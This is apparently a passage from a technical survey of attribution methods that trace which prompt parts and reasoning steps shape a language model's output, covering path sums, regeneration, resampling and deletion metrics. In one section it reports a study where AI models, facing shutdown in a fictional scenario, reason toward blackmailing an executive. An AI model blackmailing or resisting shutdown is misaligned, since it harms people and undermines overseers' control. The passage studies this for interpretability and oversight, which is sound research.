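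Read literally, the printed sum covers only paths of one or two steps, which is enough for the example above but not for longer chains. Suppose the model writes a third sentence that relies entirely on the second. The printed sum gives K 0.1 and D 0.2 and leaves the other 0.7 on the first output sentence, whereas the matrix formula gives K 0.66 and D 0.34. The printed sum therefore ranks D first, and its scores for the prompt add up to 0.3, although Walker and Ewetz state that they add up to 1. The two versions agree if the calculation starts with the latest sentence and uses the updated weights at each step, so the discrepancy is probably in the notation. Implementations of CAGE should use the matrix form.

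### Long reasoning

A complete table needs an attribution for every generated token or sentence. Computing them all is slow when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, so Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences. FlashTrace, the method by Pan and colleagues that DeltaTrace was compared with in the previous section, works with tokens but explains many of them at once.

Like ALTI+ for translation, FlashTrace splits each attention output into one vector per source token. It scores a contribution $z$ to a total $y$ by how much removing $z$ would shrink the total:

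$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big)$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. For a target passage $S$, FlashTrace first adds up what each source token $j$ contributes to all the positions in the passage. The contribution to position $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$ that does not depend on $i$, so

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

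The compute-intensive vector calculation then happens once per source token, however long the passage is. Contributions to different positions can cancel when added. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not find it harmful in practice.

FlashTrace explains the answer first. Let $w^{(0)}$ be the resulting scores for the prompt, and $\rho_0$ the share of attribution that fell on the reasoning. It then explains the reasoning, with each token weighted by the score it has just received, and multiplies the new prompt scores by $\rho_0$. Each further repetition, or hop, works the same way:

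$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first output sentence in the example is the reasoning and the second is the answer. With the same direct weights, one hop gives K 0.66 and D 0.34, the same as CAGE. When the reasoning is longer, part of the attribution in each hop falls on the reasoning again and reaches the prompt only through another hop. Pan and colleagues used one hop in all their main experiments.

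They report a speed-up of more than 130 times. For a 5,000-token passage after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. IFR uses a similar measure but scores one target token at a time. FlashTrace's advantage over IFR is much smaller when there is only a short answer to explain. On questions with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and IFR took 5.1. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for language models, was faster than both at 1.2 seconds.

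### Does tracing find better evidence?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods to fill the table. In one test, the models solved short maths problems with unrelated sentences inserted between the needed ones. The coverage score is the fraction of needed sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what an equal split among them would give. CAGE scored higher than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%.

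| Method used to fill the table | Coverage, row attribution | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context-length probing, adapted to mask sentences | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Replacing text with another model's predictions (ReAGent) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Masking sentences | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The two methods with the lowest coverage improved most, and all five had similar coverage after tracing. Results varied widely between problems, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.31.

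The coverage score's definition allows a perfect score of 1 for a map that does not separate needed sentences from unrelated ones. For example, if three needed sentences alternate with two unrelated ones, a map that gives each of the five a 20% share scores 1. Tracing mixes the sources of several output sentences, which tends to even out the shares, and part of the gain may come from this evening out.

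The deletion test is less open to this objection because its basic version depends only on the order of the scores. Walker and Ewetz applied it to whole prompt sentences. CAGE did better than row attribution in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets and two versions of the measure, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. On MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, tracing improved the deletion score for sentence masking from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). The smallest margins were negligible, such as 0.185 against 0.184 for context-length probing on a task of listing facts from the prompt.

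The interpretation of these wins depends on which output the test scored, which Walker and Ewetz describe only as the original output. If that output includes the reasoning, a method that traces the reasoning to its sources has an advantage over one that explains only the answer, whether or not those sources affected the answer.

The FlashTrace tests have this problem. Pan and colleagues measured the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, but applied the competing methods to the answer alone. On programming exercises, FlashTrace applied to the whole program had a deletion score of 0.013, while IFR applied to the last line scored 0.710. This gap reflects what each method was used to explain more than how well it explained it.

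Pan and colleagues also varied the number of hops on MorehopQA. The table's last column gives the version of the deletion score that also reflects the size of the attributions.

| Hops through the reasoning | Deletion score | Deletion score with sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

They describe the improvement from the first hop as significant, but these figures show almost none. FlashTrace's lead over IFR on this dataset, 0.128 against 0.146, must therefore come from something other than tracing, most likely scoring the answer as a whole. Tracing did help in a slower version that applied IFR to every reasoning token separately and scored 0.116. But this test also counts the reasoning's probability, so the gain doesn't establish that the traced sentences influenced the answer.

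FlashTrace did best on a task where one variable takes its value from another in a long chain. With ten steps in the chain, it placed 51% of the relevant prompt tokens in its top 10%, compared with 17% for the best competitor. Pan and colleagues do not report how much of that result came from the hop.

*Tracing the Evidence* is a fairer test, because it explains and scores the same complete response. There, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, present VTRACE, a method for models that read images as well as text. VTRACE derives a direct weight for each pair of tokens from attention, then sums over all paths with

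$$R = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

With the default discount $\gamma = 1$, this is algebraically the same sum as CAGE's, but the weights differ. VTRACE divides the whole table $\widehat{W}$ by its largest entry instead of dividing each row by its total, so a token with many routes to the response can accumulate a large score.

In one example, the model's answer depended on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the relevant part of the image 164th of 176. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing over all paths raised it to 2nd. In a wider analysis, the image received 0.7% of an answer's attribution from direct weights, 6.2% from paths of up to eight steps, and 8.5% from all paths.

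VTRACE uses masking, rather than the traced total, to divide credit between the image and the text. It masks the whole image, then all the text of the question, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the recorded response falls each time. From these drops it computes Shapley values for the image and the text, which set the image's overall share, and it rescales the image scores to match that share. The path sum still determines the ranking within the image and within the text.

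On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's deletion score (lower is better) was on average 18.0% lower than that of the best of seven other methods when the test masked both image and text. In the reverse test, which restores the highest-ranked tokens first, its score was 7.1% higher. Removing path tracing worsened VTRACE's deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the rescaling worsened it only to 0.200.

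Tracing through the reasoning helps a lot even though the test never changes a word of it. One likely reason is that, even with the text fixed, the vectors the model computes at each reasoning token depend on the image and the question. Masking a prompt sentence and re-scoring the answer captures influence through these vectors. An attention weight between two positions does not, so VTRACE probably needs the path sum to recover it. CAGE with sentence masking starts from direct scores that already include this internal influence, and its path sum adds an estimate of the influence that passes through the choice of words. The same formula can therefore measure different things, depending on the scores that go into it.

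### Tracing a conversation with tools

When an AI agent looks up records while talking to a customer, the sources of a claim can be spread over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline conversation in which the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single attribution pass gives the highest score to the message just before this claim, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The claim comes from the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a database record. The agent had found that record using the customer's ID from an even earlier message.

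Tokengeist, their method, builds a graph of such dependencies instead of a single list of scores. It attributes the claim to earlier turns, keeps up to three of them, and repeats the process for each one that the agent wrote. It stops at user messages and system instructions. When it reaches a tool's result, it follows a fixed link to the agent's request for that result and continues from there. Finally, it removes links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

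Tang and colleagues tested it on customer-service and other tool-using conversations with 3,970 labelled claims. They report that, across four open models, source recall (the share of original sources found) rose from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94% with tracing. The 11–38% range does not cover every scorer, since AT2, the attention-based method described earlier, found 45% in a single pass on one dataset. The next table gives part of the results for TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations. Edge F1 measures agreement on the individual links, and all figures are percentages.

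| Scorer | Source recall, single pass | Source recall, traced | Edge F1, single pass | Edge F1, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 88.5 | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| AttnTrace, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

AttnTrace estimates importance from attention on random samples of the text. Text similarity uses nothing from inside the model being explained, but when combined with tracing it still found more than three quarters of the sources. Tracing back through the conversation evidently makes high source recall easy to reach, and identifying the links correctly is a harder test. The fixed links from tool results to requests account for a third to a half of the gain in Edge F1, but at most 4 points of the gain in source recall on TauBench.

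The correct answers in this test are also judgements about documents. Language models drew up the dependency graphs, and people checked samples and disputed cases. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but the attention came from smaller open models that read them afterwards. Tracing also helped when the open models attributed text they had written themselves, though only on the claims whose full dependency path survived when those models rewrote the conversation. Tang and colleagues say that their scores do not measure agreement with the model's internal causes. This limitation may not matter to an overseer who wants to find the record behind a claim, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know why the agent made the claim.

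### What chaining the scores assumes

Dividing each row by its total discards the size of the effects. Suppose masking K lowers the probability of the first output sentence from 0.99 to 0.98, and masking D has a quarter of K's effect on the log-probability. The row is then 0.8 for K and 0.2 for D. The row is the same if masking K lowers the probability to 0.01 and masking D again has a quarter of K's effect. K's traced score for the second sentence is 0.66 in both cases, even though in the first case the model would almost certainly have written the first sentence without K.

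Walker and Ewetz defend the division on practical grounds. Without it, weights above 1 multiply along the paths, and in one of their examples a sentence outside the explained passage outweighed everything else. They tested the division on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, using a deletion score where lower is better. For sentence masking, the score was 0.241 without tracing, 0.212 with CAGE but no division by row totals, and 0.186 with full CAGE. For attention times Integrated Gradients, CAGE did slightly better without the division, at 0.346 against 0.351. The division clearly helped with masking, but their conclusion that dropping it consistently hurts is too strong.

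Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it also cannot show that a prompt sentence made the answer less likely. It misses some positive influence too. A prompt sentence may make the answer more likely by keeping an objection to it out of the reasoning, but CAGE leaves this effect out of the prompt sentence's score because both links, from prompt to objection and from objection to answer, are negative.

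Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would flip signs along the paths and cancel useful information, and they note that other explanation methods also suppress negative scores. In the same test with sentence masking, keeping them changed the result only from 0.212 to 0.214. However, both versions omitted the division by row totals. No tested version kept the signs while limiting the size of the weights, so the experiment can't show whether doing both would work better.

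The path sum also assumes that a later sentence draws on an earlier sentence's sources in the same proportions as the earlier sentence did. Suppose a reasoning sentence states a price and a delivery date, taken from different parts of the prompt, and the answer uses only the price. The source of the date still gets a share of the credit for the answer. Tokengeist has the same problem because, after the first step, it explains each whole earlier turn, not just the part that the claim used. Working with individual tokens reduces the problem but takes more computation.

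Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that their sum is linear while the model is not, and they compare this simplification to those in Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Integrated Gradients divides up a measured change in the score, while the path sum has no such total to match. The discount, which sets how much long paths count, also has to be tuned. Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE worked best with a discount of 1, but when they added path tracing to IFR, the best value was around 0.5.

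### Does a path sum predict the effect of any change?

When numbers in a system depend linearly on one another, you can find the total effect of changing one number on a later one by multiplying the coefficients along each path between them and adding the products. This works because each coefficient gives the change in one number per unit change in the number before it, so the change calculated at one link is the input to the next.

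Attribution scores for text can't be directly combined to trace influence from the prompt through earlier output. With deletion, the score between a prompt sentence and a reasoning sentence measures how much less probable the reasoning sentence becomes when the prompt sentence is removed. The score between the reasoning sentence and the answer measures how the answer's probability changes when the reasoning sentence is removed. But if the prompt sentence were removed, the model would still write something where the reasoning sentence was, perhaps the same sentence or perhaps a different one.

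In the running example, masking the first word lowers the probability of the second A from 0.95 to 0.60 when K is present. CAGE would turn the deletion scores for the second word, 0.054 for K and 0.460 for the first word, into weights of 0.105 and 0.895. K is the only eligible prompt feature, so it also has a weight of 1 for the first word, and its traced score is

$$0.105 + 0.895 \times 1 = 1$$

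K would get the same score for any positive effect on the first word, however small. The 0.60 behind the larger weight also depends on having a placeholder as the first word, which never happens when the model writes for itself. With K masked, the model writes either A or B first. The probability that the second word is A is then 0.90 after A and 0.10 after B. The calculation includes the 0.90, through K's direct score, but leaves out the 0.10.

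Walker and Ewetz call CAGE a structured abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's computation. Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much information passes from one token to another, and they rely on deletion tests to show that the scores predict causal importance. But their tests, like those of Yuan and colleagues, keep the recorded reasoning in place, so they cannot show whether the model would have reasoned differently without the masked text. Traced scores are therefore best used to choose which parts of a prompt to examine. Finding out how much a part contributed through the reasoning requires removing it and letting the model write again.

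## What if the model may write a different output?

The attribution methods described so far all keep the recorded output fixed, including those that trace influence along paths through it. Suppose an AI agent has sent a threatening message, and its overseer asks whether one email in the prompt led to the threat, meaning how often the agent would have made a threat without that email. The overseer can find this out by regeneration, which lets the model write new outputs from a prompt without the email.

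Let $g(Y)$ be a number that describes an output $Y$, for example 1 if it contains a threat and 0 if it doesn't. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the changed one, the effect of the change is

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[g(Y) \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[g(Y) \mid x']$$

Each term is an average over the outputs the model could write under that prompt. Statisticians call the difference a total effect because it combines direct and mediated influence.

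In the running example, let $g$ be 1 if the second word is A. The first word may now be A or B, so the probability has two terms:

$$\text{K present: } 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

$$\text{K masked: } 0.50 \times 0.90 + 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.500$$

The total effect of K is 0.375. When the first word is fixed at A, K's effect on the same probability, called the controlled direct effect, is only 0.05.

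Most of the difference comes from K's effect on the first word. If K affected only the first word, the probability that the second is A would be 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. K's influence through the first word therefore accounts for 0.32 of the 0.375, and its direct influence on the second word adds 0.055. Restoring K for the second word before the first changes the split to 0.075 direct and 0.30 through the first word.

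Regeneration is closely related to re-scoring, which counts only exact repetitions of the recorded output. K raised the probability of that output, A A, by 0.405. Regeneration also counts B A, whose probability is 0.02 with K and 0.05 without it, so the difference falls to 0.375. An exact repetition of a real reply is extremely unlikely, but thousands of differently worded replies may contain the same threat, and regeneration can count them together.

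It can also show changes in how a model reasons. In the hint experiments described earlier, Macar and colleagues found that "Wait", a word that often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in the reasoning when the prompt contained a hint.

### Turning free text into a number

A person or another model can recognise a threat, so $g$ is easy to define in that case. Measuring how much a summary has changed is harder. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of scoring the change, as part of an attribution framework called MExGen.

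| Score | What it measures | Needs new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability per token of the original output under the changed prompt | No |
| Sim | Similarity of the vectors that represent the two texts | Yes |
| BERT | How well the words of the two texts match in meaning | Yes |
| BART | Probability that a separate model assigns to the original output after reading the new one | Yes |
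| Log NLI | Log-odds that the new output follows from the original, according to a model trained to judge this | Yes |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried SUMM, which works much like BART but uses a summarisation model. They computed attributions with each score and compared how they ranked the parts of the input. The text-based scores often agreed well with each other. The Spearman correlation between the BERT and SUMM rankings was 0.75 for summaries by DistilBart and 0.83 for answers by Flan-T5-Large, both small models. The Log Prob rankings clearly differed from the others, and the BERT rankings were closest to them.

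We should expect log-probability scores and text-based scores to disagree sometimes. If a deletion lowers a word's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, a model that always writes the most probable token still writes that word. The log-probability falls but the text does not change, so a text-based score assigns the deleted part no importance. Text-based scores can also be poor measures of what matters to the reader. Changing one year in a summary barely affects its similarity to the original, while a harmless paraphrase may affect it more.

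The researchers recommend Log Prob when a model's probabilities are available, because its attributions did well in deletion tests under three different scores. However, in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more respondents thought BERT's attributions better explained how the model had produced its summary. The survey measured plausibility, so it cannot show which attributions were more faithful.

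Shapley values can divide a text-based score too. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, generate a response $r(S)$ for each sampled subset $S$ of the prompt's tokens and compare it with the response to the full prompt:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\big)$$

TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words. A token's score is the average similarity for subsets that contain it minus the average for those that don't. These averages omit the Shapley formula's weighting by subset size, so the score is only loosely a Shapley value. TokenSHAP always includes the subsets that omit exactly one token. If the sample contains only those subsets, the ranking is the same as for leave-one-out deletion.

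Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But random scores also produced a gap of 0.017, which should be near zero, so the test is weak evidence that TokenSHAP recognises irrelevant words.

### Replacing a step of the reasoning

Regeneration can also start in the middle of an output. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses this to find the sentences in a model's reasoning that most affect its final answer, so the features are the model's own sentences instead of parts of the prompt. The procedure for a sentence $S_i$ is as follows.

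1. Keep the reasoning before $S_i$ and let the model write the rest 100 times. Each run begins with a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$.
2. Keep the reasoning up to and including $S_i$, and again let the model write the rest 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, as measured by embedding similarity.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets:

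$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$A'$ is the final answer in the first set, and $A$ is the answer in the second. The third step is necessary because a replacement that only rewords $S_i$ reveals little about what $S_i$ contributed.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 reasoning texts in which a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters attempted ten difficult mathematics problems. The texts averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer most, and calculations influenced it less. But calculations ranked highest in an older test, which interrupts the reasoning and forces the model to answer immediately.

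One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence when measured by regeneration, but not when the model was forced to answer immediately, because it had not yet done the conversion.

The same team also tried a method that keeps the recorded text, blocks all attention from later tokens to a chosen sentence, and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change. They describe this as a direct effect, whereas resampling measures the total effect. Across the 20 texts, the rank correlation between the two methods averaged only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less text between them to carry indirect effects. Sampling noise in the regenerated texts also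 lowers the correlation, so the difference between direct and total effects doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

Deleting tokens from a fixed text suggests that different steps matter. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) repeatedly deletes the token whose removal least reduces the log-probability of the remaining reasoning and answer. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, equations and symbols survived longest, while words that narrate or organise the reasoning survived about as often as they would under uniform deletion. The models, problems and units all differ from those in *Thought Anchors*, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the difference in results makes sense, because a model that has written a plan can redo a missing calculation if it is allowed to continue, but not if the text is fixed.

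A model can also bring back an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before a sentence's content stays out of the rest of the reasoning, and call this count the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance using only runs in which the content never returns.

Macar and colleagues tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant faces shutdown and has compromising information about the executive responsible. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the final decision (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. They take this as evidence that the self-preservation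 statements were mostly rationalisations, but caution that stated reasons may not match what happens inside the model.

Choosing runs by what the model wrote later can also bias the comparison. A run may lack a certain idea because the model had already switched to a different plan for another reason. In that case, not all of the change in outcome is due to the missing sentence.

Macar and colleagues also compared replacement sentences that the model produced at a given point with replacements written by hand or taken from other reasoning texts. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the model's own replacements had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 25% to 28% of the others. The model's own replacements also changed its final decisions more. An unnatural insertion can therefore make a reasoning step look less influential than it is, because the model may ignore or correct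 the insertion.

In another experiment, they changed only the name on a CV and let Qwen3-8B reason about whether to interview the candidate. On average over eight CVs, a regression linked 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision to the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning. This effect through the reasoning was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs. If the regression is right, an attribution that fixed the reasoning and explained only the final "yes" or "no" would miss most of the name's effect.

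### Chance differences and shared random draws

Two sets of outputs differ by chance even when the prompt is the same. In the running example, with $n$ new outputs for each version of the prompt, the standard error of the estimated effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875 \times 0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.599}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 outputs each, this is 0.06, which is precise enough to detect an effect of 0.375 but not one of 0.05. KL divergence can't be negative, so any chance difference between the two sets looks like influence. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when few (for example, fewer than ten) of the replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original.

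One remedy is to use the same random draws in both runs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max construction, which picks the token

$$y = \arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(w) + u_w\big]$$

The numbers $u_w$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token $w$ with probability exactly $p(w)$. Once the draws are known, the probabilities determine the choice. Reusing the draws with different probabilities therefore shows which token the sampler would have picked. If it picked A when A's probability was 0.6 and B's was 0.4, it will pick A again with the same draws if the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3.

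With only two tokens, the rule is equivalent to drawing a number between 0 and 1 and writing A if it is below A's probability. The table uses one draw for each word of the running example.

| Draws for the two words | Output with K | Output with K masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | A A | B B |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | A A | A A |
| 0.95 and 0.15 | B A | B B |

K makes a difference to the second word in the first and third rows. Averaged over all possible draws, its effect is still 0.375, because each run on its own follows the model's usual probabilities. Only the variance changes. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derive the change for two models that answer the same questions, and the same algebra applies to one model with two prompts:

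$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

The covariance measures how much the two runs tend to succeed or fail together under the same draws. In the example it is 0.0625, so sharing the draws reduces the variance from 0.359 to 0.234 and gives the same precision with 35% fewer outputs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples when comparing models on standard tests. If the covariance were negative, sharing the draws would increase the variance.

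Shared draws can also be used to analyze one recorded output instead of an average. If the model wrote A A with K present, the first draw must have been below 0.90 and the second below 0.95, which has probability 0.855. The draws that would also give A as the second word with K masked have probability 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.49. So the chance that the second word would still have been A is 0.49/0.855, or 57%. If the draws for a text were not saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for sampling draws that are consistent with the text.

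That 57% depends on the sampler as well as the model. With independent draws it would be 50%, even with the same model probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened in a particular case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that this use of the Gumbel-max construction always makes the originally observed token more likely. Some of the resemblance between an original text and its counterfactual version therefore comes from the construction itself.

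The resemblance can also fade as the text goes on. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a story and reused the draws, the new version began identically but ended with a reunion instead of a loss. In a larger test with small edits to model replies, continuations that reused the draws stayed closer to the originals than those with fresh draws. But each draw belongs to a position in the text, so one extra word early on gives every later word a different draw. Shared draws will therefore probably save less in long outputs.

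Chatzi and colleagues used the method to separate the direct effect of sex on income from its total effect. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records, changed a person's sex, and regenerated either the income alone (the direct effect) or everything listed after sex, including occupation (the total effect). In both cases, most incomes stayed the same or changed in men's favor. The total effect varied more from person to person. The original records had the same median income for men and women, so comparing medians would have missed the effect.

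### What regeneration costs

Regeneration takes a run of the model for every new token, and it needs many outputs per prompt to reduce the noise. For leave-one-out deletion on a document with 98 sentences, re-scoring takes 99 runs, including one for the full document. Regeneration takes about 3 million runs if the model writes 100 replies of 300 tokens for each version.

Resampling a long reasoning text takes even more computation. For a typical text in *Thought Anchors*, sampling 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues say the amount of computation is the main limitation of resampling, and they consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

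To reduce computation, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides only selected ones into phrases or words. It also keeps the number of changed prompts proportional to the number of parts. In the CV experiment, Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence but pooled similar sentences from many reasoning texts. This gave them reliable estimates for kinds of sentence, though not for any single sentence.

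### When the sentence no longer appears

Regeneration suits questions about behaviour that an analyst can recognise in any wording, such as whether an agent makes a threat or which candidate gets an interview. It is also the right test before removing an instruction from a system prompt, because users will receive newly written replies after the change.

It is less suitable for tracing a particular sentence. For example, the earlier summary gave an unnamed mayor the invented name Ellen Carter. If the analyst deletes the document's sentence about the mayor, most new summaries may not mention a mayor. The total effect on the name's appearance would be large, which correctly shows that the deleted sentence led the model to mention the mayor. But it would not explain why the model wrote "Ellen Carter" rather than another name.

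The analyst could look only at new summaries that name a mayor. But there might be few of them, and they could differ from the others in more than the missing sentence. Re-scoring "Ellen Carter" after the original words avoids this problem because the summary still refers to the mayor in every run.

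## How should each kind of explanation be tested?

Re-scoring and regeneration can give different results, so a test of an attribution has to match what the attribution explains. Nguyen proposes that the test should change only the eligible features, leave in place whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the change in the same score that the attribution divided among those features.

The table applies this rule to the explanations described so far. Its last row extends the rule to regeneration, which Nguyen treats as a separate question.

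| Explanation | Features to mask | Output that stays in place | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | prompt and generated prefix | none of the prefix | log-probability of the explained token |
| Prompt-conditioned | prompt | generated prefix | log-probability of the explained token |
| Span-level | prompt | recorded output | summed log-probability of the passage |
| Total effect | prompt | none | average of $g$ over new outputs |

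The procedure is otherwise the same for all four.

1. Rank the eligible features by their attributions.
2. Mask the highest-ranked feature, then the two highest, and so on.
3. After each step, measure the quantity in the last column. Re-scoring takes one run of the model, while regeneration takes a new sample of outputs.
4. Repeat the test with the features in random order, and compare how quickly the score falls.

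The random orders are necessary because masking almost any text can make a recorded output less probable. The test for a contrastive explanation uses the same steps but measures the log-probability of the token minus that of the foil.

Masking one feature at a time repeats the calculation that produced the leave-one-out scores, so it can't test them independently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore treat leave-one-out as the best possible method when the test removes a single source. Masking several features together is an independent test, because leave-one-out never measures their joint effect. When the model regenerates its output, the analyst also needs fresh outputs for the test, because reusing the old ones would repeat their chance errors and make the attribution look more accurate than it is.

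### Two rankings that each fail the other's test

Suppose the prompt in the running example also contains a formatting cue, F, which was present in all the earlier calculations. When K is present and F is masked, the probability that the first word is A stays at 0.90. The probability that the second word is A becomes 0.70 after an A and 0.15 after a B.

With the first word fixed at A, masking F lowers the probability of the second A from 0.95 to 0.70. Masking K lowers it only to 0.90. If the model may write a new first word, the probability with F masked is

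$$0.90 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.645$$

With K masked it is 0.500, as before, and with both present it is 0.875.

| Quantity measured | Loss from masking F | Loss from masking K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second A, first word fixed | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Probability of the recorded output A A | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Probability that the second word is A, after regeneration | 0.230 | 0.375 |

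A prompt-conditioned method should rank F first. This ranking passes the matching test, which keeps the first word fixed, because masking F then lowers the probability more than masking K does. The ranking fails if the output is regenerated after masking, because masking K then lowers the probability more. A ranking by total effect puts K first, so it fails the test with the first word fixed.

Both failures occur because F acts only on the second word while K acts mostly through the first, not because the method is faulty. An engineer who ran the wrong test might discard a sound method, or might delete K from a system prompt because its prompt-conditioned score was low and then find that the model's replies changed a lot.

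### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the score against the number of features masked, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts with all the features masked and restores them in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

Insertion and deletion tests can give different results when a prompt repeats a fact. Suppose a ranking puts one copy of the fact first and the other last. The insertion curve rises as soon as the first copy is added back, but the deletion curve stays high until the last copy is removed. Reporting both curves therefore gives more information than reporting either one alone.

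The deletion scores given earlier for FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and CAGE are a measure called RISE, after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers. Let $s_k$ be the log-probability of the recorded response after $k$ of $n$ masking steps. The measure rescales the scores so that the full prompt has the value 1 and the fully masked prompt has the value 0, then takes the area under the curve:

$$r_k = \frac{s_k - s_n}{s_0 - s_n}, \qquad \mathrm{RISE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{r_{k-1}+r_k}{2}$$

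Liang and colleagues describe the version released with FlashTrace, which masks tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps. It clips values to the range 0 to 1, then replaces each value with the lowest one reached so far, so the curve never rises.

This last adjustment can hide a later recovery in the log-probability, so a ranking can get an excellent RISE score by producing one very disruptive input early. Suppose the response has a log-probability of −20 with the full prompt and −60 with everything masked, and that after three steps it drops to −70 because the partly masked prompt disrupts the model's predictions. Then $r_3$ is −0.25, which becomes 0, and the curve stays at 0 for the remaining 17 steps even if the log-probability recovers to −50.

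RISE depends only on the order of the features. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, also takes the size of their attributions into account. Let $m_k$ be the share of the positive attribution that belongs to tokens not yet masked. MAS adds a penalty for the gap between this share and the remaining score:

$$c_k = r_k + |r_k - m_k|$$

The metric limits the result to between 0 and 1, stretches the curve to fill that range, and takes the area under it. Suppose masking the top token lowers $r$ to 0.1. If that token had 90% of the positive attribution, $c$ is 0.1. If it had only 50%, $c$ is 0.5, because the remaining tokens have half of the attribution but support only a tenth of the score.

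Both formulas can be used with different targets, because $s$ could be the log-probability of a single token or an average over regenerated outputs. But in the papers on FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and CAGE, $s$ is the log-probability of recorded text under a changed prompt, so their tests are span-level.

### Predicting the effect of removing several sources

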